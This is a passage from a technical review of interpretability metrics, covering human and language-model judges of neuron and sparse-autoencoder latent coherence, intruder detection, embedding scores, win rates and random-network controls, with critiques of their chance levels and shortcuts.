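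The paper argues that subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking of the two models. In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which is 23 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 points above it for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 also had less room above its baseline. People achieved about 57% of the possible improvement on both models (23/40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32). The experiment shows that the original three-point lead isn't reliable, but not that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

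### Comparing neurons with dictionary features

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised 2026) used the task to test whether combinations of neurons are easier to understand than single neurons. The researchers recruited 481 people and tested 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, an older image classifier.

For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the layer's activations on those images as sums of ten patterns, without negative numbers. These patterns are called dictionary features, and like SAE latents, each one can involve many neurons. They compared the neuron with the feature that was most often the strongest on those images.

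They ran the experiment on ResNet-50 twice. The second time, they made elimination harder by choosing bottom images from the same ImageNet categories as the top images, or from related categories where necessary. If the top images showed dogs, for example, the bottom images would too. They used the same control for VGG16.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
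| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary features in all three experiments. Matching the categories widened the gap for ResNet-50 from about 5 to 9 points, so elimination doesn't explain the advantage. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that this control had only partly worked.

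The way Colin and colleagues chose the features may also have helped. Splitting 300 images into ten patterns is similar to sorting them into groups, so the top images for one pattern are likely to be more alike than the neuron's own. The results show that a neuron's top images contain more coherent subsets. They are weaker evidence about features learned from a whole layer's activity on a full dataset, which the researchers leave for future work.

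The ranking of two networks can depend on whether researchers test neurons or combinations of neurons. MIS scores for neurons are higher for VGG16 (89.27%) than for ResNet-50 (87.40%). In the paper's experiments, people also did slightly better on VGG16's neurons, although the difference was not statistically significant. They did better on ResNet-50 only for dictionary features, which are combinations of neurons. The two studies are therefore compatible, although the paper presents its results as a contradiction of MIS.

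### Predicting where a feature activates

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses one query image instead of two, so participants can't answer by elimination. They see nine top images for an SAE latent, heatmaps of where it activates in them, and a synthetic image that activates it strongly. They then click on the part of the query image, which is new to them, where they expect the latent to activate.

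The score depends on the heatmap of the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share of pixels below the heatmap's mean. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the strongest point scores about 1, and a click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. Random clicks have an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the mean. This matches the 0.5 that the researchers call the chance level only if half the pixels are below the mean. If 80% are, as can happen when a latent activates in one small spot, the expected score is 0.35.

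The study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people, including written descriptions of the latents from a second task. The median score for clicks was 0.86 for ViT-B, a standard classifier trained on labelled images, and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the four foundation models, which are trained for general use. Among those four, CLIP and DINOv3 scored highest and DINOv2 lowest. Yet people felt most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's latents, so a set of images can seem to have an obvious meaning that doesn't help much with a new image.

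Models whose latents activate in small, well-defined areas had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.91 across the six models. The shifting chance level can't explain this, because random clicks score lower on such latents.

People could still raise their scores by clicking on the main object without understanding the latent, much as people in the 2021 study reached 60% without references. Repeating the task without references would measure this effect. The task also tests only where a latent activates in an image already known to activate it, so it can't show whether the latent also responds to many unrelated images.

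### Using MIS to find matching units

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) use MIS to test a theory about why some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best solution to a classification problem has each neuron represent one of the variables that generated the data. If two networks both come close to this solution, a monosemantic neuron in one should have a counterpart in the other. To test this, they use MIS as a proxy for monosemanticity and find each neuron's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any neuron in another network.

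In all 12 comparisons among four vision networks, neurons with a higher MIS tended to have closer counterparts. The relationship was weaker for three small language models, which Zhou and Klindt tested on single words. (Example embedding scoring applies a similar matching test to longer text.) Accuracy for these language models was so close to 100% that the researchers had to use the values before conversion to probabilities. For neurons recorded in the brains of two macaques, the correlations were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant.

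The results for vision networks suggest that MIS picks out units that reflect something in the data, since a pattern peculiar to one network would be unlikely to appear in another. But they don't show that those units are monosemantic. Most vision networks probably have detectors for colours and simple textures, whose top images are easy to match. These detectors could produce the same correlation even if MIS failed to separate monosemantic from polysemantic units among the more complex ones. A stricter test would compare only units from the same layer with similar sensitivity to colour.

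## Finding the intruder among text examples

A unit in CLIP has one activation for a whole image or caption, but an SAE latent in a language model has a separate activation for every token and may be active on only one word in a passage. A judge therefore needs to know which words activated the latent to see what several passages have in common. Paulo and Belrose accounted for this when they adapted word intrusion to passages of text. In word intrusion, people look for the word that doesn't belong. Their preprint came out in July 2025, and a revised version covering more latents appeared at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR.

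### The task

The latents in the human comparison come from four SAEs, each trained on a different layer of the small language model SmolLM2 135M. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents, and 32 of them can be active on any one token. A question about a latent takes four steps to build:

1. Sort the texts that activate the latent by activation strength and divide them into ten groups of equal size, called deciles.
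2. Pick a decile and draw four texts from it, each 32 tokens long. Highlight the tokens on which the latent is active.
3. Draw an intruder, a text that activates other latents but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, as many as the activating texts have on average, rounded down.
4. Show the judge all five texts as a numbered list and ask for the number of the intruder.

The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

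One of the paper's diagrams shows a latent for units of measurement. Here is a question put together from its snippets, with invented highlights in bold:

1. 10 **tons** of wheat in
2. 2 **g** of sand
3. The dog **was** walking in
4. 2000 **kg** of steel were
5. 10 **days** since

The intruder is number 3, because the highlighted words in the other four texts are all units, even though wheat, sand, steel and days have little in common. A judge can get this right without naming the concept "units of measurement". The question would be harder if the intruder were about ten dogs and had "10" highlighted, because the judge would have to distinguish numbers from units.

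### How people and language models did

Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves to get a human baseline. In the preprint, their accuracy was 65% on 56 latents and 78% on texts from the top decile. In the published version, which covers 105 latents, the figures are 64% and 78%. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

They then gave questions about the same latents to Claude Sonnet 3.5. The correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.84 in the preprint and 0.83 in the published version. Chance accounts for some of the disagreement, since each latent's human score is based on only 10 to 20 questions. With 15 questions, the score for a latent whose true accuracy is 64% has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

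Most latents scored higher when the human looked for the intruder than when the model did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the human could remember earlier questions about the same latent, while the model had no memory of them. They mixed questions about different latents together to reduce this advantage, but couldn't remove it.

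A weak judge can give good latents low scores. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude, averaged 27%, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human scores.

Even a strong judge can fail this task if its answers are limited to too few tokens. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the task on a network that predicts protein structure, with stretches of 33 amino acids as the texts. In an early pilot, every latent scored close to chance, so they tested the task on 20 latents that each respond to one kind of amino acid, which should have been easy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17% when they limited its answers to 16 tokens and 97% when they allowed 512. These known cases showed that low scores could come from the test setup rather than from incoherent latents.

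#### Scores for mixtures of concepts

A fairly high score doesn't require a single concept. Suppose the judge looks for texts that resemble none of the others and picks one of them at random. The expected scores are then:

| Texts that activate the latent | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One concept | 100% |
| Two concepts, half each | 75% |
| Four concepts, a quarter each | 46% |
| One concept in half, the rest unrelated | 38% |
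| All unrelated | 20% |

If a latent responds to two unrelated concepts, the four activating texts will all share one concept or split two and two in half of the questions. The intruder is then the only text that shares no concept with another, and the judge finds it. In the other half, the texts split three to one, so two texts share no concept with another and the judge has an even chance of picking the intruder. Such a latent could therefore score 75%, which is higher than the human average of 64%. Only scores well above 75% are good evidence for one concept, and only if they come from more than 10 or 20 questions.

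### Clues in the highlights

The highlights show the judge which words matter, but they can also reveal the intruder. A latent may be active on several adjacent tokens or always on the same kind of word. Random highlights in the intruder are more likely to be scattered, or to land on a comma or "the". A judge could pick out the intruder by its arbitrary-looking highlights, without understanding the other texts.

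Jedryszek and Crook found that a rule that uses only the positions of the highlights finds the intruder 80.4% of the time if the activating stretches are centred on the strongest activation and the intruder's highlights are random. To avoid this problem, they copied the intruder's highlight positions from another stretch that activates the latent. The same rule then succeeded 20.4% of the time, which is practically chance.

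In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a similar problem in fuzzing, a test in which a judge reads an explanation of a latent and decides whether the highlighted tokens in a text fit it. Chen built fuzzing questions with delphi, the library that also contains Paulo and Belrose's two tests. A rule that only checked whether one particular position was highlighted averaged 97.8% accuracy over activating and non-activating texts. Language models don't necessarily take this shortcut. In stored fuzzing runs from another source, they rarely followed a clue of this kind when it pointed to the wrong answer, although Chen had only 16 such cases per judge. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent check on Paulo and Belrose's intruder questions.

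Copying the positions still leaves the highlighted words visible. In Jedryszek and Crook's 5,640 questions, a rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude, at 34.3%. In 150 of the questions, the intruder happened to have mostly the same amino acid highlighted as the other stretches. Claude's accuracy on these was 15.3%, no better than guessing. (The prompt told Claude to consider the identity of the amino acids first, which probably made it rely on them more.)

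Suppose a latent is active on "bank", but only when the text is about rivers. If the four activating texts have "bank" highlighted and the intruder has "because", a judge can easily find the intruder without noticing the rivers. A high score would then support the claim that the latent responds to "bank", but not that it responds to river banks. Testing the second claim would require intruders that contain "bank" in the financial sense. Jedryszek and Crook recommend matched intruders of this kind for studying context.

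A latent can also score low even when it responds to a real pattern in the context. One latent scored 42%, below the 50% cutoff, but the histidines and cysteines (two amino acids) it was active on were six times as likely to be at a known zinc-binding site as histidines and cysteines in general.

### Strong and weak activations

In Paulo and Belrose's results, accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than for the weakest activations, but stayed well above chance throughout. Latents that scored between 80% and 100% overall stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, while the others fell more sharply. So the top texts are a good guide to the weaker ones for the most coherent latents, but less so for the rest.

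Whether latents look better than neurons can depend on the range of activations sampled. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate a layer's computation. They used the sort eval from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which tests how well a judge can tell a unit's examples from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the features' when the examples came from the whole range.

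#### An intruder from another decile

The ordinary test takes all four activating texts from one decile, so it can fail to detect that a latent responds to different concepts at different strengths. For example, if a latent responded strongly to units of measurement and weakly to football scores, each question would contain only one of the two concepts, and the latent could score 100%.

Paulo and Belrose ran a second experiment in which all five texts activate the latent but the intruder comes from a different decile. If a latent represents one concept that is either present or absent, its strong and weak examples should look similar, and accuracy should be about 20% for any two deciles. If the concept comes in degrees, like heat, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones. It also shouldn't matter much whether the intruder is the stronger or weaker example.

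Llama 3.1 70B answered these questions for 3,700 latents. It was right 51% of the time when the four texts came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one. When the four texts came from low deciles, it almost never beat chance, and its accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder came from a high decile. Random highlights can't explain the 51%, because every highlighted token in this experiment activates the latent.

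Neither prediction fits these results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both monosemantic and simply on or off, and they see no clear evidence for concepts that come in degrees. They don't explain why accuracy fell below chance. A likely reason is that strong examples resemble each other more than weak ones do, so a weak example stands out among four strong ones. But a strong example among four weak ones may be the clearest case of what the five share, so the judge rejects a weak one instead.

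Suppose the weak examples for the units latent are "page 12", "a dozen people", "in 1998" and "twice as long", and the real intruder is "2000 kg of steel". A judge might decide that the theme is quantities and choose "in 1998" as the intruder.

On this reading, a latent's meaning becomes broader as its activation gets weaker, and a description based on the top decile is too narrow for the other deciles. The experiment can't show whether the weak examples share a broad concept or are a mixture of several. The ordinary test helps a little, since judges still beat chance in the low deciles, which means the weak examples must have something in common.

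### Example embedding scoring

Intruder detection needs a capable language model to answer dozens of questions per latent. Paulo and Belrose's other test, example embedding scoring, uses a small embedding model instead and works much like the Machine Interpretability Score for images. It takes a set $E^+$ of texts from one decile of the latent's activations and a set $E^-$ of random texts that don't activate it. It also takes one more text of each kind as a query, $q^+$ and $q^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average cosine similarity between a query and the texts in a set, the two similarity differences are

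$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+).$$

Each difference is positive if the query is closer to its own set than to the other one. Suppose the activating query has an average similarity of 0.50 to the activating texts and 0.30 to the non-activating texts, and the non-activating query has averages of 0.35 and 0.40, in the same order. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.20 and $\Delta_-$ is 0.05.

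An AUROC has to measure both queries in the same direction, here towards the activating texts, so the sign of $\Delta_-$ must change. The comparison in the example is between 0.20 and -0.05, and the activating query wins. The latent's score is the AUROC over many such draws. (The paper doesn't mention the change of sign. Anyone who compared $\Delta_+$ with $\Delta_-$ directly could get a score near 0.5 for a perfect latent.)

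An incoherent latent can score well on the Machine Interpretability Score merely because its non-activating examples are all alike. This is unlikely here because the texts in $E^-$ are random.

#### Results with and without fine-tuning

In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the sentence encoder that ConceptSim uses, with only 22 million parameters. The top decile was easier than the others to distinguish from non-activating texts. When they compared deciles of the same latent with each other, most AUROCs were close to 0.5, even for distant deciles, but comparisons with the top decile gave values from 0.64 to 0.70. Swapping the two sets doesn't change the score, so this test could not have revealed the asymmetry found in Llama's answers.

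Across the 56 latents, the embedding scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human intruder scores, far below the 0.84 for Claude.

For the published version, Paulo and Belrose switched to a larger encoder, with 400 million parameters, and trained it for the task. They took about 300 units from a transcoder for another language model, Pythia-160M, and trained the encoder to give similar vectors to texts that activate the same unit. The correlation with human intruder scores was 0.78 with this training and 0.42 without it. A language-model judge reached 0.75 in the same comparison, so the encoder, still a small model, now seems to match that judge, although Claude's correlation was higher at 0.83. The paper's conclusion still describes embedding scores as less closely correlated with human scores, which was true of the preprint.

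The trained encoder also works on other networks, but not equally well. Its scores correlated with a language model's intruder scores at 0.84 on SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and at 0.67 on units from another Pythia-160M transcoder.

### Why whole-text embeddings miss the active token

An embedding model compresses all 32 tokens of a text into one vector, and the token that activates the latent is only a small part of the text. For example, "2000 kg of steel" may well be closer to a text about steel prices than to "2 g of sand".

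A simple calculation shows how small that part can be. Suppose that a text's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, that these all have the same length, and that different tokens have a similarity of 0. Two texts that each have 32 different tokens, $k$ of them shared, then have a similarity of $k/32$. If they share only the active token, the similarity is 0.03. Two texts on the same subject that share ten tokens have a similarity of 0.31, whether or not they activate the latent. Real encoders give some words more weight than others, but an ordinary encoder cannot identify the word that activates the latent. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that it can interpret the highlighting symbols.

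*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with real embeddings. Two long sentences about grants differ only in that one has "may be" and the other "may very well be", and their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. A latent that detects negation would then be active on only one of the two sentences, even though the encoder gives them nearly the same embedding.

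The correlations in the published paper are consistent with this. Two of the paper's tests rely on written explanations. In fuzzing, the judge sees highlighted tokens, while in detection, the judge sees the text without highlights and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it.

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding scores, before training | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Embedding scores, after training | 0.87 | 0.52 |
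| Human intruder scores | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Before training, the embedding scores agreed better with detection scores, which are based on the text as a whole. After training, they agreed much better with fuzzing scores, as the human scores do, apparently because the encoder had learned to use the highlights. Some of the agreement could still come from clues that the highlights provide in all of these tests.

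Any similarity score that embeds whole texts can understate the coherence of a latent that responds to single tokens. Suppose the similarities of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a shared active token adds 0.03 to the similarity of each top pair. The WinRate is then only 0.59, even if the latent responds to just one word. A low score on long texts is therefore weak evidence that a latent is incoherent.

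A high score can mislead too. The top texts for a latent that is active on semicolons might be mostly legal contracts, which are so similar that the latent would look like a detector for legal language. The caption scores for CLIP are less prone to these errors, because a CLIP unit responds to the caption as a whole.

Researchers who don't want to train an encoder can embed a shorter stretch of text around the active token. In the calculation above, a shared token in a stretch of five adds 0.20 to the similarity instead of 0.03, and the WinRate rises to 0.92. But five tokens may leave out a word like "river" that shows which kind of bank is meant. Scoring a latent at several lengths would show how much of the similarity comes from the active token and how much from the text around it.

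## Asking a model which set of images is more coherent

"Win rate" has two meanings in research on coherence. The similarity win rate measures how often a unit's top pairs are more alike than random pairs. For the other kind, a judge sees the top images of two units and picks the more coherent set, and a method's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its unit's images. People were the judges in the test of the MonoSemanticity score. Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, can judge thousands of these comparisons.

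Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, used three of these models to compare their own method, DUNE, with the original neurons, seven kinds of SAE and a transcoder. (That version of the study still calls DUNE by an older name, ELUDe.)

### How DUNE splits a neuron

DUNE replaces a neuron with several subunits, ideally one for each concept. It assumes that when two images activate a neuron for different reasons, different units in the previous layer supply the input. The method has four steps:

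1. Collect the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each patch, calculate the contributions of the previous layer's units, much as Dreyer and colleagues did. Unit $j$ contributes $W_j q_j$, its connection weight times its activation.
3. Group patches with similar contributions, using the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. Each group becomes a subunit.
4. Divide each weight $W_j$ among the subunits. If unit $j$ matters clearly more to some groups than to the rest, the subunits for those groups share the whole weight. Otherwise all subunits get equal shares.

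Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins, and its inputs are a fur unit (weight 0.6), a string unit (0.4) and an indoor-lighting unit (0.2). The dog subunit gets the whole fur weight and half the lighting weight, and the violin subunit gets the rest. For a dog indoors, with fur and lighting both at 1, the neuron's value is 0.8, of which the dog subunit supplies 0.7 and the violin subunit 0.1.

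The shares always add up to the original weight, so the network's output doesn't change. But an SAE only approximates the activations. Replacing DINOv2's activations with an SAE's approximation lowered a classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9% for a matching pursuit SAE and to 81.3% for an archetypal SAE. The judges favored these two SAEs most.

### Two grids and three judges

For each unit, the team made a three-by-three grid of the nine ImageNet images that activate it most. For each pair of methods, they drew 50 pairs of units and showed the grids to Qwen3-VL-30B, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B. The prompt defined a coherent unit as one for which most images share a single nameable concept, such as an object, a part, a colour or a texture. Each model described both grids and then had to choose the more coherent one, and the majority vote decided the winner.

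A model may tend to choose the first grid whatever it contains, so the team showed every pair in both orders. A model that always chose the first grid would then give each method one win per pair. This bias pulls the win rates towards 50% but favours no method.

The table compares the win rates with the study's embedding-based measure, which a later version calls the C-Score. This measure is a form of the MonoSemanticity score that uses only a unit's top 100 images. It compares the images using the network's own vectors, taken from the patch where the unit is most active. All figures are percentages. ViT-B/16 is a classifier trained on labelled images.

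| Method | DINOv2: win rate | DINOv2: C-Score | ViT-B/16: win rate | ViT-B/16: C-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | 67.0 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 71.1 |
| Archetypal SAE | 62.2 | 51.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 60.4 | 56.9 | 57.6 | 56.9 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 58.3 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 53.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 52.7 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| TopK SAE | 48.9 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| Original neurons | 45.4 | 36.2 | 38.7 | 36.4 |
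| Standard SAE | 38.4 | 19.3 | 47.9 | 54.6 |
| Transcoder | 37.2 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 46.3 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 29.4 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 31.8 |

Win rate and C-Score rank the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for DINOv2 and 0.90 for ViT-B/16. The transcoder is the clearest exception. On DINOv2, it has almost the same C-Score as the BatchTopK SAE, but it won only 37% of its comparisons, while the SAE won 58%.

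DUNE's lead is less certain on DINOv2 than on ViT-B/16. The published 95% intervals on DINOv2 are 64.9% to 69.2% for DUNE and 59.9% to 64.4% for the archetypal SAE, so they narrowly avoid overlapping. But they are only as wide as one would expect if every choice were independent, and the judges saw each pair of grids twice, once in each order. If they nearly always chose the same grid both times, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide, and these two would overlap.

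A majority vote also hides how often the judges agree. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash gave the same answer for 91.0% of 8,600 images in a related task, deciding whether a proposed concept was present in each of a neuron's top 20 images. However, both worked from captions that GPT-5.4-mini had written, so they couldn't disagree about what the pictures showed. The researchers had also selected neurons whose top images were similar according to CLIP, which probably made "present" the usual answer. Two judges who each said "present" for a random 90% of images would agree 82% of the time. Two models can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human judgments.

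### Where judges and embeddings disagree

The later version of the DUNE study adds semi-NMF, a variant of the non-negative matrix factorization that Colin and colleagues used. On DINOv2, semi-NMF won 78.1% of its comparisons and DUNE won 66.9%. CLIP similarity gives the opposite order, with the top 30 images of a unit averaging 55.9% for semi-NMF, 59.9% for the original neurons and 68.0% for DUNE. Semi-NMF thus won most of its comparisons even though its top images are less alike, as measured by CLIP, than those of the original neurons.

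The judges may have detected similarities that CLIP's vectors give little weight to. A vision-language model can recognise that nine unrelated objects are all ocean blue, or that dog ears and toy windmills are both triangular. Semi-NMF's first nine images may also be coherent while the next 21 are not. In the judges' comparisons on ViT-B/16, semi-NMF came only eighth out of twelve, so it doesn't do well on every model. Showing the DINOv2 grids to people would help settle which measure is right.

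In another experiment, the judges' ranking may have been wrong. Bağcı and colleagues compared five ways of building units for DINOv2. One divided each neuron's weights at random, and another was a k-means version of the cluster-based alternative to DUNE. The judges ranked the random split fourth and the k-means clusters last, although the random split had a C-Score of 35.7% and the clusters had 78.6%. The C-Score is biased towards these clusters, but they also beat the random split, by 27.3% to 13.4%, on a test without that bias, which measured how well a single concept predicted a unit's activations.

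One possible reason is that the judges saw whole images, with nothing to show where the unit was active. If a unit responds to patches of gravel, its top images might show a dog, a car and a bench, all on gravel. The C-Score compares the gravel patches, while a judge may see three unrelated objects.

A published example suggests that the judges tend to assess coherence by identifying objects. All three rated a DUNE grid of nine dogs more coherent than an archetypal SAE's grid of mixed animals and things. They explained why the second grid was incoherent by listing its contents, but their lists don't match. InternVL3 described one image as a roof, Qwen3-VL as solar thermal tubes and Gemma as bamboo. They also disagreed on whether another image showed a cat, a cougar or a lion. The dogs are surely the more coherent set, but listing objects would be a poor way to discover that a unit responds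 to parallel lines.

DUNE's ranking also varied more under the judges than under the C-Score. In eight further tests, with other layers, networks and numbers of units, the judges ranked it first four times. In the other four tests, they ranked it between second and fourth out of six, although it had the highest C-Score each time.

### What a win over another method means

A judge who has to choose between two poor sets still produces a winner. Suppose a judge picks the coherent grid whenever exactly one of the two is coherent, and otherwise guesses. If a share $a$ of one method's units and a share $b$ of another's are coherent, the first method's win rate is

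$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b).$$

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two methods' shares of coherent units. A method with 30% coherent units wins 60% of the time against one with 10%, and so does a method with 90% against one with 70%. DUNE's 77.9% win rate on ViT-B/16 would correspond to a lead of 56 percentage points over its average competitor, which could mean 100% against 44% or 60% against 4%.

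The average win rate in such a tournament is always 50%, however good the methods are. A method's win rate can also rise just because a weak competitor joins. Adding grids of random images as a competitor would provide a fixed reference point, since a method that wins only half its comparisons against them produces images with no coherence that the judges can detect.

Judges can also rate one set at a time. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the coherence of sets of words describing directions inside CLIP, on a scale from 1 to 5. Simply choosing the words closest to a direction produced very coherent sets, but these captured only a narrow part of what the direction represented, so a high rating doesn't show that the description is complete.

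*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) asks the judge for the size of the largest coherent group in a set, and the researchers check the answers by hand. A set of five parrots and four rulers would score 5/9, or 0.56, regardless of the images for other units. This score is easier to interpret than a win rate, but it still needs a comparison with random images, because a judge may find a few images in any set that seem to belong together.

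### A yes-or-no verdict on each neuron

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses GPT-5.4 to judge one neuron at a time. GPT-5.4 receives the neuron's top 20 images, with heatmaps of where the neuron is active, and judges whether a single visual feature explains all the images. The study compares neurons that have a close counterpart in another model, which it calls Rosetta neurons, with neurons that don't. Each group's score is the share of its neurons that get a "yes".

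The researchers scored five samples of 100 neurons from each group at each model size. In larger models, more of the Rosetta neurons got a "yes" and fewer of the others did. This happened in OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), in DINOv2 and in image generators.

The heatmaps help with the gravel problem. If a neuron's top images show bicycles, trains and toy cars, and the heatmaps are bright only at the wheels, GPT-5.4 can identify what the images share. Under the prompt's instructions, stripes, curved edges or glossy surfaces also each count as a single feature, even if the objects differ. But the instructions also allow features that are hard to name, which makes it easier for GPT-5.4 to find a theme where there is none.

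People also find such themes, as the annotators in the BERT study sometimes did in random sentences. Vision-language models may be more easily influenced by irrelevant pictures than people are. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) asked both to rate words for qualities such as how easily they call up a mental image. Showing an unrelated picture raised people's ratings by only 0.05 points on average. The models' ratings generally rose too, many of them significantly more than people's. Rating words is a different task from judging coherence, so a more direct test would be to give GPT-5.4 sets of 20 random images and measure how often it answers "yes" without good reason.

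The share of neurons judged monosemantic also depends on the number of images. It fell as GPT-5.4 saw more images, and began to level off at about 20. This drop is expected, because two images nearly always have something in common, and each additional image may be an exception. The percentage of neurons judged monosemantic therefore means little without the number of images. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same from 2 images to 50, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage.

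#### Predicting which new images activate a neuron

To check whether GPT-5.4 understood the images it was shown, the researchers asked it to predict activations for five samples of 100 random neurons from an OpenCLIP model. For each neuron, they first showed it the top 20 images with their heatmaps. They then showed it ten new images without heatmaps, in random order, and asked which would activate the neuron. Five of the new images were the next-highest in the neuron's ranking, and five came at random from the bottom half.

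GPT-5.4 classified 79.2% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. On average, it missed about 1.5 of the five activating images and wrongly included about 0.6 of the other five.

This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can extract useful information from the top images, since the neuron's activations determine the correct answer, not anyone's opinion. But the test is fairly easy, because the activating images come from just below the top 20 and the others come from the half of the dataset that activates the neuron least.

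It also doesn't test the verdict on monosemanticity. As in the matching task for people, a neuron that responds to both parrots and rulers could still get a perfect score. The average accuracy could come from a judge that is always right about 58% of the neurons and guesses for the rest, or from one that is moderately good on all of them. Comparing accuracy between neurons that got a "yes" and those that got a "no" would at least show whether the verdicts are related to predictability.

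Even perfect predictions would not settle how broad a single concept may be. The researchers point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if mammals count as one concept, but polysemantic if each species is a separate concept. They therefore use the verdicts to compare groups of neurons, not to define monosemanticity.

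## The same scores on random networks and untrained features

In BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found recognisable patterns in the top-activating sentences of random directions about as often as in those of neurons, so coherent top inputs don't prove that training produced the unit. Concluding from a high score that a network has learned a concept therefore requires a control, which is the same score calculated where training can't have produced a concept. If the control scores much lower, training probably explains the difference. If it scores about the same, the high score isn't evidence of learning, though the network may have learned things that the score doesn't measure.

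An SAE latent depends on two trained systems, the network and the SAE itself. The SAE has an encoder, which calculates the latents' activations from the network's vector, and a decoder, which contains the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ that add up to the reconstruction. Researchers can make any of these parts random:

| Control | Network | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | Random | Trained | Trained |
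| Frozen decoder | Trained | Trained | Random |
| Frozen encoder | Trained | Random | Trained |
| Untrained SAE | Trained | Random | Random |

Scoring a random network tests whether the network's training matters for the score. Randomizing the SAE's encoder or decoder instead tests only what the SAE's training adds, because the network still has the concepts it learned.

### Scores of written explanations

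Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
- a model with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
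- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with noise as input, so that a word gets a new random vector each time it occurs

The noise version shows the score when the input contains nothing to detect. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether highlighted tokens fit that explanation, which is the fuzzing test.

In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping AUROCs, while the noise version stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored lower. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

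The paper plots the averages without listing them, but it lists scores for a few randomly chosen latents of the largest model. In layers 0, 4, 8 and 12, the eight latents from the trained model average 0.92, those from the random network with trained embeddings 0.83, and those from the noise version 0.51. Eight latents are too few to measure the gap between trained and random, but both score far above the noise version. The noise version's low score also makes it unlikely that the judge was using clues in the positions of the highlights, as Chen's simple rule did, because such clues should have raised that score too.

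#### Why single tokens score well

One latent in layer 16 of the random network with trained embeddings activates almost only on the word "record". Its top texts include ones about publication records and a refinery running at a record rate. Its explanation scored 0.969, higher than those of most of the listed latents from the trained model.

A random network applies the same fixed calculation to the vector for "record" every time the word appears, even though it has not learned what the word means. The surrounding words change the result, but part of it stays the same, and an SAE latent that points in the direction of that part is enough to detect the word. In the noise version, "record" has no fixed vector, so its occurrences share no direction for a latent to match.

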